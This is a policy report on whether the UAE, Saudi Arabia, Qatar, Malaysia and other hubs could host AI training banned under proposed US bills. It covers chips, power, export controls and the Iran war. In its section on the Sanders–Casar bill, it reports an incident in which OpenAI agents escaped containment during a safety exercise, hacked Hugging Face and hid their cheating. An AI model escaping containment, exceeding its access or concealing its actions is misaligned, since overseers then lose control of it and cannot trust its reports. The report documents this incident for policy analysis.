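# Gulf States and Other New Computing Hubs as Possible Havens for Banned AI Training

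## What training could be banned, and what a haven would need

An AI training haven is a country or territory where a developer could do AI training that another government prohibits, either because local law permits it or because nobody there enforces the prohibition effectively. The idea is hypothetical so far, because the United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, has no general ban on training advanced models. It has become a practical question because the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Malaysia and several other countries are building very large data centres for AI. Members of the US Congress also proposed outlawing some kinds of training in September 2026.

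A common objection to any national ban is that it would move the work without ending it. The wider argument about competitiveness is usually that American companies would stop while Chinese companies carried on. In the haven version, the American companies move, usually to the Gulf. Leahy and Alfour write in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* that US companies could build their data centres in countries "such as the UAE or China" and develop superintelligence there. Both write for ControlAI, a campaign group that wants a worldwide prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that can outdo humanity as a whole. Their evidence that a company would move is weak. They cite a New Yorker report that Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, once suggested playing world powers off against one another, perhaps in a bidding war, which is quite different from moving a data centre to escape a law.

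Investors in the region had suggested a milder version in 2024. Courtney Powell of the venture capital firm 500 Global told the news outlet Semafor that the Gulf could look like a refuge to small start-ups burdened by uncertain rules in the United States and Europe. Powell also recalled a fellow investor's idea of a Gulf economic zone without copyright, where developers could train models without facing lawsuits. Semafor found no sign that Emirati leaders would consider it. It also noted that advanced chips need an American export licence and that the United States has far more of the skilled people, obstacles that any larger scheme would also face.

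### What a training run is, and where it can happen

A large AI model is essentially a long list of numbers, called model weights, and training sets them. Computer chips run a batch of text or other data through the model, measure how wrong its predictions are, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this step hundreds of thousands of times. The developer then usually trains the model further on tasks such as programming, rewarding answers that pass a test. Engineers measure the size of the whole training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes (FLOP), and call the processing capacity behind it "compute".

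Developers need tens of thousands of chips for large training runs. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, can perform about 10^15 operations a second, but reaches perhaps 40% of that in a real run. At that rate, a run of 10^25 operations would take one chip nearly 800 years, or 10,000 chips about a month. A run ten times as large would take 30,000 chips a little over three months. Newer chips are faster, but developers have mostly used the extra speed for larger runs.

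The chips also have to be close together. Each handles part of the job, and they must combine their results before the next step can begin, so a slow connection leaves thousands of expensive chips idle. Some companies now spread a single training run over several sites, but they need very fast dedicated links.

Distance from customers matters much less. A chatbot has to answer within seconds, which favours servers near its users, but no customer is waiting for a reply during a training run. Engineers can start and supervise the run from another continent. The training data has to be sent only once, and the result is a file of weights that fits on a few hard drives. Anyone with a copy can run the model or train it further. Technically, then, a data centre in Abu Dhabi can train a model for a company in California and send it the weights the day training finishes.

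### What the law prohibits today

The two best-known US state laws on advanced AI impose duties on developers but ban no training, so a developer that meets those duties may train a model of any size. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, gives them 72 hours to report a critical incident and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026) by The Paypers, a trade news site.

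A newer Californian proposal goes further, though it would still restrict one kind of training rather than ban it. State senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act on 7 December 2026, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). The bill would cap the share of computing power that the largest developers may devote to AI systems that build more capable successors, and would make them wait before using a new model internally to train other models.

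Congress has similarly modest bills before it. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, promoted by Rep. Whitesides's office, would have the federal standards institute, NIST, track how far AI is improving itself. According to Rep. Lieu's office, the AI Kill Switch Act would require the largest developers to keep the means to shut down their systems. Neither bill would give anyone much reason to move a training run abroad, except perhaps to avoid the paperwork.

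### The Sanders–Casar bill

The proposals for outright bans followed an incident in July 2026. More than a thousand OpenAI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). On 3 September Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill they unveiled on 23 September combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause.

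The permanent ban covers building or deploying artificial superintelligence. Stan (2026) reported in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the bill text defines superintelligence as either a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. At the start of the month, the sponsors, Sanders and Casar, had set a lower threshold in their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. It included systems that match human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks" and systems that somebody could easily modify to do so. Under either wording, a developer cannot be certain beforehand whether a planned run falls under the ban, because a model's abilities only become clear during training and testing.

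The pause is easier to apply. It would cover systems trained with 10^25 operations or more, start at once, and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. After that, developers and sellers of such systems would need a charter from the department to operate. Outside estimates put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about twice the threshold, so the pause would stop work on systems well below the level of today's most capable ones. The pause would give companies a stronger motive to look for a haven than any other part of the bill.

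It is less clear how much else the bill would forbid. According to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), Casar spoke of a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans or to modify their own functions. Stan, working from the section-by-section summary, described self-modification only as a warning sign to watch for. If Casar's account is right, the ban might cover existing models, since the OpenAI agents in the July incident tried to hide their cheating, as Axios noted.

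Individuals who break the law would face up to 20 years in prison. Companies would face forced dissolution, which the sponsors call the corporate death penalty. Sanders and Casar compare these penalties to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

The bill had no number when its sponsors unveiled it, and it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Associated Press report in ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). President Donald Trump, who could veto it, told the UN General Assembly the same week that whoever wins superintelligence wins. If Congress has not passed the bill by early January 2027, it lapses with the session, and its sponsors would have to introduce it again. Some people who share the sponsors' worries also object. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence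 Act*, the cognitive scientist Marcus (2026) opposed a permanent and unilateral ban but allowed that a temporary pause, even of several years, may be necessary.

### Khanna's bill on self-improving AI

At the end of September 2026, Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, planned to introduce the Human Control Over AI Act, which he summarized for CNBC (Stan, 2026, *'Civilizational extinction risk'*). Until federal safeguards exist and a new agency approves the activity, the act would prohibit recursive self-improvement, as well as models that alter their own main goals or the controls that contain them and shut them down. *Anthropic warns that AI could soon escape human control* (Isidore, 2026) describes full recursive self-improvement as AI systems advancing themselves without human involvement.

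That agency would license the training and deployment of models, focusing on OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and independent auditors would work inside every frontier lab. Employees who disable safeguards, kill switches, logging or containment would face criminal penalties, as would anyone who knowingly deploys an unauthorised system. Khanna's summary, as Stan relays it, does not mention a prison term for the training itself.

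The two bills pose different problems for a would-be haven. The Sanders–Casar pause is triggered by the size of a training run, so evading it requires a large cluster. A ban on self-improvement would depend on how a model is developed, and some self-improvement research consists of many smaller experiments. A modest foreign site might be enough for part of that research and would attract less attention.

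### Whether the bans would follow Americans abroad

Sanders and Casar would forbid any "person or entity" from developing or deploying superintelligence, and would punish attempts to "violate or circumvent" the ban and the pause. Their summary does not specifically mention US companies or citizens acting in other countries. This omission matters because American courts presume that a federal statute applies only to conduct inside the United States unless Congress clearly provides otherwise, a rule the Supreme Court restated in *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* in 2010. General words such as "any person" do not normally overcome the presumption. An earlier Senate bill, the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025*, is more explicit and targets "United States persons" who advance AI capabilities inside China.

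Still, the Sanders–Casar bill could reach training done abroad. A prosecutor could argue that a company that moves a planned run to Abu Dhabi is circumventing the pause. Development also includes writing the code and supervising the run. If researchers do that work from San Francisco, much of the prohibited conduct takes place in California, and a company that wanted to be safe would have to move its people too. And since the ban extends to deployment, a superintelligent system trained abroad could not lawfully be sold in the United States, so its maker would lose one of the most valuable markets. These questions are unsettled, and a single sentence in a final text could decide most of them.

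The reach of Khanna's proposal abroad is even harder to judge. Under the published outline, the administration would try to stop "China and other adversaries" from building dangerous AI, using export controls aimed at them and agreements that it could enforce. The Gulf states are American partners and would not obviously count as adversaries. But the new agency would also regulate the advanced chips that the labs use, and Congress might be able to extend that power to chips located abroad.

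For foreign companies on foreign soil, both proposals rely on diplomacy and export controls. Many people in the industry would put the diplomacy first, and Casar acknowledged that some of them reject a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has said that he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies were pausing too, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic has favoured trying to slow down on a similar condition, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. The most developed design for such an agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in California. Its *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by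 the United States and China that would limit the scale of training, restrict dangerous research and verify compliance, since the parties do not trust each other. Leahy and Alfour want commitments that take effect only once enough countries have joined. Under either plan, a Gulf state could remain a haven only by staying outside the agreement and withstanding pressure from its members.

### Training bans, chip controls and construction bans

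The haven argument often slides between three kinds of restriction that work in different ways.

A ban on a kind of training applies to the developer, whatever chips it uses and whoever owns the data center. Its weak point is that the developer can avoid it by training in a country without such a ban.

An export control on chips binds sellers by limiting which countries and companies may receive advanced AI chips, so it can have effects in places where the US Congress has no authority over what people do. But it is a poor substitute for a domestic training ban, because it does not restrict what companies train on chips that stay in the country.

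A ban on constructing data centres binds builders but would let training continue in existing data centres. In March 2026 Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed such a ban, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would halt new construction until Congress passes a law against the dangers of AI. Leahy and Alfour think existing data centres might be enough for superintelligence, because developers keep finding ways to do more with the same equipment. They cite an estimate by Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, that GPT-2, an early language model, may have cost around $43,000 to train and that an equivalent would now cost about $73. Part of that saving comes from better chips, which an old data centre would lack, so the figure overstates what existing sites could gain.

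The construction ban fits the haven argument best. A company that cannot build data centres at home, but may lawfully train models anywhere, has a strong reason to build abroad and breaks no law by doing so. The moratorium's drafters seem to have foreseen this, since their bill would also restrict exports of advanced chips to countries without comparable laws on AI safety and worker protection. Evidence that data centres are moving to the Gulf supports the claim that construction can move, but whether prohibited training could follow is a separate question.

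### The six conditions of a haven

A country would have to meet six conditions to serve as a haven, and strength in five would not make up for lacking the other.

- Chips: a frontier run takes tens of thousands of advanced AI chips, and neither Malaysia nor the Gulf states manufacture their own.
- Power: 100,000 chips of the H100's generation draw roughly 150 megawatts day and night, so the host needs spare generating capacity and a grid that can deliver it.
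- Money: a cluster of that size costs billions of dollars and loses much of its value within a few years, as faster chips arrive.
- Know-how: a run produces a frontier model only if experienced people choose the data, write the software and fix the failures, and most of those people work for companies in the United States and China.
- The host's permission: a government that controls land, electricity and visas can stop any large project on its soil, so it has to want the training or at least tolerate it.
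- Freedom from a foreign veto: the host's consent is worth little if another government can withhold the chips, attach conditions to their use or punish the people who run them.

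## The data centres: what is announced, licensed and running

Of the things a haven needs, chips and power are the easiest to exaggerate. A government can announce a campus years before construction begins, and a buyer with American approval to purchase chips may not have a building with enough electricity to run them. Most of the capacity that Gulf governments and their partners had announced since 2025 was still unbuilt in December 2026.

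The industry measures data centres by the electricity they can draw, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, 1,000 MW). Some figures cover only the computing equipment and others include the cooling, and companies often don't make clear which they mean. The best independent estimates come from Epoch AI, which uses satellite images, permits and company disclosures, according to its *Methodology*. It converts the chips at each site into "H100-equivalents", the number of H100 chips that would have the same computing power.

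### The United Arab Emirates

The biggest Gulf project is the UAE–US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi. Donald Trump and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, attended its unveiling in May 2025. The plan was for a 5 GW campus on ten square miles, powered by nuclear, solar and gas, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The plan reserved the computing capacity for large American cloud companies and other approved cloud providers. G42, an AI company controlled by the UAE's national security adviser, leads the project, and its subsidiary Khazna Data Centers is building it.

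Stargate UAE is the first gigawatt of the campus and the part furthest along. OpenAI will use it, and Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank are partners. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, put the cost at $30 billion. G42 probably owns the chips, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, so OpenAI would rent both the building and the hardware from an Emirati company.

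The project is slightly late. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* promised the first 200 MW in 2026. Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who runs the Abu Dhabi state investor Mubadala, narrowed that to the third quarter, The National (2025) reported. Khazna announced on 8 December 2026 that it had finished the two buildings for those 200 MW. They were then entering commissioning, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. In that phase engineers test the power, cooling and equipment before customers move in, so the campus was probably not yet doing regular work for OpenAI.

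Nagraj (2026) reported in *UAE–US AI Campus* that Khazna was also about to deliver a 100 MW data centre in Ajman, a smaller emirate to the north. Amazon, Microsoft and other cloud companies already had smaller sites in the country.

Forecasts differ on when the full gigawatt will be ready. In October 2025 G42 expected to need three years, which would mean late 2028, according to The National's *Stargate UAE progress* (2025). Epoch AI projects 1,000 MW in the first quarter of 2028, with chips equivalent to about two million H100s, at a cost of $37.9 billion.

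The other four gigawatts are much less certain. G42 was in advanced talks with Google, Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD, among others, according to Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025). Since then the war with Iran has led officials to rethink where to put that capacity.

### Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia's national AI company, Humain, has larger plans but has made less progress. The kingdom's sovereign wealth fund owns 51% of it and the oil company Saudi Aramco owns 49%. Humain aims to have 3 GW of AI data centres by 2030, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). The Saudi business newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026) gives a figure of more than 6 GW but no target date.

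In November 2025, Humain said that it would buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, but hours later Washington authorised no more than 35,000 (Hancock, 2026, *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*). The Saudi crown prince was visiting Washington at the time, and during his visit Elon Musk announced a 500 MW data centre that his company xAI, now part of SpaceX, would develop with Humain.

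A smaller deal is closer to completion. In October 2026 Humain and Nvidia announced plans to deploy around 27,000 chips, with up to 84 MW of capacity. The first phase is planned for the fourth quarter of 2026, with larger deployments from mid-2027. An American customer, which Humain did not name, will take 50 of the 84 MW, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

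Humain's largest site is at Oxagon, the industrial zone of the Neom development on the Red Sea. Humain and the developer DataVolt have started work on the first 100 MW of a planned 1.5 GW, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026). A later report gave a total of 360 MW, opening in phases from the fourth quarter of 2027. The two totals may describe different stages of the campus, and 360 MW is a better guide to what could exist by 2028. The first customer is Nebius, a Dutch cloud company, which has a preliminary agreement for up to 50 MW, according to Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026). Nebius would rent that capacity to its own customers, so almost any developer that Nebius accepts and the chip rules allow could train there.

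Combs (2026) reported in August, in *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco*, that Humain has also been adding systems with AMD and the network company Cisco. Amazon's cloud region in the kingdom was due to open before the end of the year. A firm figure for what Humain has running is hard to find, but nothing in its announcements suggests hundreds of megawatts.

### Qatar

Qatar's position is the reverse of Saudi Arabia's, with many licensed chips but little sign of data centres to house them. On 23 November 2026 the United States approved the export of 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar, according to Morningstar's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026). Up to 200,000 will go into American-owned data centres in the country, and the rest are for Qai, the state-owned AI company. All 300,000 would need between 600 and 900 MW of power.

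Qai's first deployment is modest by comparison. Qai is installing chips in an existing data centre owned by the Qatari operator MEEZA, which will also run and monitor them, according to Gulf Times' *Qai, MEEZA to deliver advanced AI infrastructure services* (2026). The companies gave no capacity figure. They are targeting enterprises that want to keep data under Qatari law, and serving that market does not require a giant cluster.

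### Malaysia

Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait from Singapore, has more data centres in operation than the Gulf states have on their new campuses. The boom began when Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 and developers looked for land and power nearby. In 2025 industry counts put Johor's running capacity at roughly half a gigawatt, with several gigawatts more under construction or planned. Those counts include ordinary cloud computing and storage as well as AI. Running capacity has presumably grown since then.

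Ownership is also more scattered than in the Gulf. Private companies such as Princeton Digital Group, DayOne and the Malaysian conglomerate YTL own the buildings and rent space to cloud companies and AI developers, several of them Chinese. Some tenants bring their own chips and others rent them from a middleman. No state-backed company controls the whole cluster, and a developer who wanted 100,000 chips working on one task would need a single campus with enough room and power.

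### Israel, India and the overall picture

Nvidia's partners plan to use more than 200,000 of its chips in Israel by 2030, Morningstar reported on 1 December 2026. That would be a lot of computing power, but several companies will share it. The sites announced in India are on the scale of Abu Dhabi's first phase and are also years from completion. They include a gigawatt-scale Google project in Visakhapatnam, announced in October 2025.

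| Host | Capacity announced | Chips licensed by Washington | Running in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | 5 GW campus, including 1 GW for Stargate UAE | Up to 35,000 for G42 in November 2025; looser rules since July 2026 | First 200 MW of the campus built but still in commissioning; smaller cloud sites |
| Saudi Arabia | 3 GW by 2030; more than 6 GW in longer plans | Up to 35,000 for Humain in November 2025 | No firm total; 84 MW Nvidia programme just starting |
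| Qatar | No firm figure in megawatts | 300,000 in November 2026 | First Qai chips going into an existing data centre; size undisclosed |
| Malaysia | Several gigawatts, mostly in Johor | No national total | Roughly half a gigawatt in Johor in 2025, all uses together |
| Israel | More than 200,000 Nvidia chips by 2030 | No separate figure | No firm total |

### Why developers build there

Developers are drawn to the Gulf and other new hubs mainly by electricity. By 2024 American developers were struggling to get enough power at home, and IFP, a Washington think tank, warned that most AI training might have to happen outside the United States unless the country built power plants faster. It cited Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in G42 and a proposed 5 GW campus in Brazil. Gulf states have cheap gas, strong sunshine, empty land and, in the UAE, nuclear power.

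Gulf governments can also decide quickly, and they need not worry much about opposition from local residents. In Abu Dhabi the state allots the land, arranges the power and provides much of the money. In the United States, by contrast, 71% of adults opposed AI data centres in their own area in a March 2026 Gallup poll, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map*.

So far, though, the Gulf has not built faster than the Americans. Khazna took about 19 months from the announcement to finish 200 MW of buildings, with more than 5,000 workers on site. Musk's Colossus 2 in Memphis began with the purchase of a warehouse in March 2025 and had 1,246 MW of computing equipment by early December 2026. It is now the largest AI data centre in the world, according to the Chinese news site TMTPost in *马斯克：Colossus 2数据中心IT电力容量将在约30天内翻倍*. American developers have got round the power shortage, often by installing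 their own gas turbines.

The UAE's location helps less with training than its promoters suggest. The U.S. Department of Commerce noted at the launch that nearly half the world's population lives within 3,200 km of Abu Dhabi. That proximity is useful mainly to companies whose models answer customers' questions.

### Heat, water, power and money

Summer temperatures in the Gulf pass 45°C, so cooling takes more electricity than in a mild climate. Operators can save some electricity by evaporating water, but the Gulf states get most of their fresh water from desalination plants, which use a lot of energy. Newer chips can be cooled by liquid circulating in a closed loop, which uses less water but still needs electricity. Johor has rain, but treated water is limited there too, and in late 2025 the state government said it would stop approving the types of data centre that use the most water.

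Power is abundant in the Gulf, but according to Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, the Abu Dhabi campus at full capacity could use as much electricity as a quarter of the UAE's current demand. Full capacity is 5 GW, which implies national demand of about 20 GW. The UAE can manage the first gigawatt, but the other four would need many new power plants.

Money may be the tighter limit for Saudi Arabia. Stargate UAE's estimated cost of $37.9 billion is about $38 million per megawatt, including chips. At that price, Humain's 3 GW would cost more than $110 billion. Humain has disclosed far less financing than that: a framework for up to $1.2 billion towards 250 MW, and contributions of about $2.6 billion linked to the Aramco deal. It was also seeking a first $2.5 billion from other investors. Chips are the most expensive component, so tenants who bring their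 own would cover a large part of the cost. Even so, most of the 3 GW has no publicly known source of funding.

Every host also depends on Nvidia or AMD to deliver chips. When Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026, Gulf governments worried less about their existing contracts than about Washington approving fewer exports, according to Hancock. Huang returned within two weeks, but the episode showed how much of the region's AI policy depends on one supplier.

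### What the war with Iran did

The war began in February 2026, when the United States and Israel bombed Iran and Iran retaliated against Gulf states that host American forces. On 1 March drones hit two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and a nearby explosion damaged a third in Bahrain. Two of the three zones in Amazon's UAE region went offline. The Uptime Institute, a data-centre advisory body, described the strikes as the first confirmed military attack on a major cloud provider (Tom's Hardware, *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*). Another Iranian strike reportedly damaged Amazon's operations in Bahrain about a month later (Pattanaik, 2026, *Amazon’s Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say*).

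In mid-September Amazon told customers that it could not recover data stored only in one of the UAE zones, and its Bahrain region was still effectively offline, according to *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026). The strikes had caused fire and blast damage, and water from the fire-fighting had also ruined equipment. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said that they had attacked Amazon because it supported the American military.

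Stargate UAE has not been hit so far. In April Iran's armed forces published a video that named it as a possible target and showed a map of its supposed location. Two people familiar with the matter confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has attacked during the war.

Emirati officials are revising their plans for the campus, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Four of the six people who told Reuters about the review said the project would probably become a network of data centres across the country. The first phase should go ahead at its current site, with some added protection. For the rest, officials are considering underground halls, sites inside the mountains of the northern emirates, blast-resistant concrete, interceptors and jamming equipment. G42 said work was progressing as planned, and Reuters could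 not establish how close the government was to a final decision.

Spreading computing over several sites suits ordinary cloud services but is awkward for training, which then needs very fast links between the sites. Distances in the UAE are short enough to make such links possible, though expensive. A direct hit during a run would destroy little of the model, because developers regularly save copies of the weights and can keep them abroad. They would still lose hardware worth billions, and few companies have a spare cluster large enough to continue the run.

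### What 100,000 chips could train

A worked example shows how much of this capacity a banned training run would actually need. Suppose that a developer has 100,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, the type planned for Stargate UAE, and uses them for 90 days. Nvidia's specifications give each chip a top speed of about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision, a common number format in training. In practice chips spend much of their time waiting for data from one another, and some break down, so assume that the cluster achieves 35% of its top speed. Ninety days are 7.776 million seconds:

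100,000 × 2.5 × 10^15 × 0.35 × 7.776 × 10^6 ≈ 6.8 × 10^26 operations

The same chips can run about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which developers increasingly use for part of the work, so the true total could be higher.

The power requirement is less certain. A rack of 72 such chips draws about 135 kilowatts, or 1.9 kilowatts per chip, which gives 190 MW for a cluster of 100,000, excluding storage and cooling. The Saudi deal for 27,000 chips and 84 MW implies 3.1 kilowatts per chip, or 310 MW for the cluster, perhaps because it includes cooling and some spare capacity. A reasonable middle figure is 250 MW. Over 90 days, the cluster would then use 540 gigawatt-hours, a little over 1% of the UAE's electricity demand in that time.

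This cluster would reach 10^25 operations, the trigger for the pause in the Sanders–Casar bill, in about 32 hours. It would reach 10^26, the threshold for a frontier model under California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, in 13 days. By the end of the 90 days, it would have performed almost seven times that many operations.

The example is harder to compare with current frontier models, because the leading companies no longer publish the size of their training runs. Outside estimates put xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, so the example would have been a record run in mid-2025. The computing capacity of the largest AI data centre sets a rough limit on what a developer can train in one place. According to Epoch AI, that capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024. On that trend, the largest site at the end of 2026 would have about 1.4 million H100-equivalents,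 five to six times the example's 250,000, and could perform nearly 4 × 10^27 operations in the same 90 days. Today's best models may well have used a few times 10^27 operations.

### Which hosts could do it, and when

None of the Gulf states could do the 100,000-chip run in early December 2026. The UAE is closest. Its first 200 MW would power between 65,000 and 100,000 GB300s, depending on the estimate of power per chip used, but the buildings have only just entered commissioning. If the chips arrive on time, the UAE could probably manage a run of roughly this size during 2027. Malaysia's data centres have enough electricity in total, but it is split among many buildings with different owners and tenants, and no operator is publicly known to have 100,000 current-generation chips in one cluster.

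By 2028, a finished Stargate UAE could do the example run in about 11 days, or more than 5 × 10^27 operations in 90 days. Saudi Arabia could also do the run by then if the Neom site opens on schedule and one tenant takes most of it, or if Musk's 500 MW project goes ahead. Qatar will have the licensed chips but would need to build or find several hundred megawatts of capacity for them in two years, which is possible but fast. Malaysia is also a plausible candidate. The full 5 GW in Abu Dhabi and Humain's 3 to 6 GW are still only plans.

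A run that breaks a proposed law can be much smaller, however. The 34 MW of Humain's Nvidia project that the American customer has not reserved could power about 11,000 chips. If those chips are comparable to the GB300, they could reach 10^25 operations in 12 days. The 35,000 chips that the US government authorised for G42 in 2025 could do so in four days. A developer who wanted only to get round the Sanders–Casar pause would therefore find enough hardware in the Gulf soon, perhaps within months. A developer who wanted to build the world's most capable model would have to wait for Stargate UAE and would probably still fall short.

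In 2025 some forecasters thought the UAE might have the world's most powerful training site by 2029. This was reasonable at the time, because the largest AI data centre in early 2025 had only about 200,000 H100-equivalents and the UAE planned a single 5 GW site. Since then Abu Dhabi has built 200 MW and begun to split up the rest.

American companies have meanwhile greatly expanded their plans. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects that the site will have 5.1 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2028, two and a half times as many as Stargate UAE would have when finished. SpaceX has 3.6 GW under construction and wants to add about 13 GW in 2027, a target that Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026), in *Elon Is Doing It Again*, consider possible. Some of these plans will be delayed or dropped too. OpenAI abandoned a plan to enlarge its site at Abilene, Texas, to 2.1 GW, and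 another of its Texas sites had no running capacity when Epoch AI reviewed the two sites in 2026.

A US moratorium on new data centres would make the forecast more likely to come true, because American sites would stop growing while Abu Dhabi kept building, but it might not be enough. Musk said on 6 December that Colossus 2 would double its capacity to roughly 2.5 GW within about 30 days. If he is right, a construction ban that took effect in early 2027 would still leave the United States with a site more than twice as large as Stargate UAE is supposed to be in 2028.

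## How US export rules decide who gets the chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls, decides whether American companies such as Nvidia and AMD may sell chips to a buyer in Abu Dhabi or Johor. Before each shipment, the exporter has to establish what the chip is, which country it is going to, and who will receive and use it. Those facts usually determine whether the exporter needs a licence.

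BIS's authority extends beyond the US border. Taiwanese factories make most of these chips, but the Export Administration Regulations cover them because making them requires American software and equipment. The regulations also cover resale, so a company in Abu Dhabi may need US permission to pass its servers on to another firm in the same city.

### Which chips the rules cover

The current performance categories date from October 2023, when BIS rewrote its chip controls in the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Category 3A090.a covers the chips that developers use to train large models. A chip belongs there if its "total processing performance" is 4,800 or more. To get that score, the exporter takes the number of operations the chip can do per second, in trillions, and multiplies it by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 does about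 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

990 × 16 ≈ 15,800

The newer GB300 scores at least 40,000, more than eight times the threshold. A smaller chip can also fall into the category if its performance per square millimetre is high enough. Without this rule, a manufacturer could get round the limit by selling one large processor as several small ones.

Category 3A090.b covers weaker chips, mostly those that score between 2,400 and 4,800. Few developers would choose them for a frontier run. In June, BIS confirmed in its *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) that the controls also apply to products that contain the chips, so buying complete servers does not avoid the controls.

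### How BIS sorts countries

BIS puts almost every country in Group B, which has little effect by itself. Group A lists countries with closer ties to the United States. Its most favoured column is A:5, which includes most NATO members and Japan. A:6 is a shorter list of other partners, such as Singapore. Group D lists countries the US government is concerned about, with a column for each kind of concern: national security (D:1), nuclear weapons (D:2), chemical and biological weapons (D:3), missile technology (D:4) and arms embargoes (D:5). China, Russia and Iran are in D:5. A country can appear in several columns.

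The United States first restricted AI chips for China in October 2022. A year later it extended licensing to the Gulf, partly because officials feared that Chinese companies would get the chips there. From 17 November 2023, exporters needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country in country groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, unless that country was also in A:5 or A:6. They also needed one to supply a company anywhere if it or its ultimate parent was headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country.

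BIS drew up the D:4 list to control missile parts, long before AI data centres were a concern. BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* (2011) already had Saudi Arabia and Qatar on the list, and Malaysia in none of the D columns. Because of this older list, the Gulf states came to need licences for AI chips and Malaysia did not, without anyone having to compare the risks of their data centres.

### The diffusion rule and the gap it left

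In its last days in office, the Biden administration replaced this system with a worldwide one, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, and companies had until 15 May to comply. It sorted countries into three tiers by perceived risk, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. Close allies could buy chips almost freely, while embargoed countries could buy practically none. The middle tier included the Gulf states, Malaysia, India, Israel and most other countries. Each could import the equivalent of roughly 50,000 H100s by the end of 2027, unless it or its companies obtained special approval. American cloud companies could get such approval but could not put more than 7% of their AI computing power in any one middle-tier country.

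The rule would have been a serious obstacle to a haven. Under the 7% limit, a large cloud company could not have moved its main training work to Abu Dhabi. The rule also controlled exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models, so a developer might have needed permission to send a finished model from one country to another.

The Trump administration scrapped the diffusion rule in May 2025, 48 hours before companies had to comply, according to a report that week from Kharon, a firm that sells data on sanctions and trade risks. It did this through a press release and an instruction to its enforcement staff, but the text stayed in the regulations. BIS sent a replacement to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew it two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). In July, the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler,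 told Congress that the administration no longer intended to replace the rule, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026).

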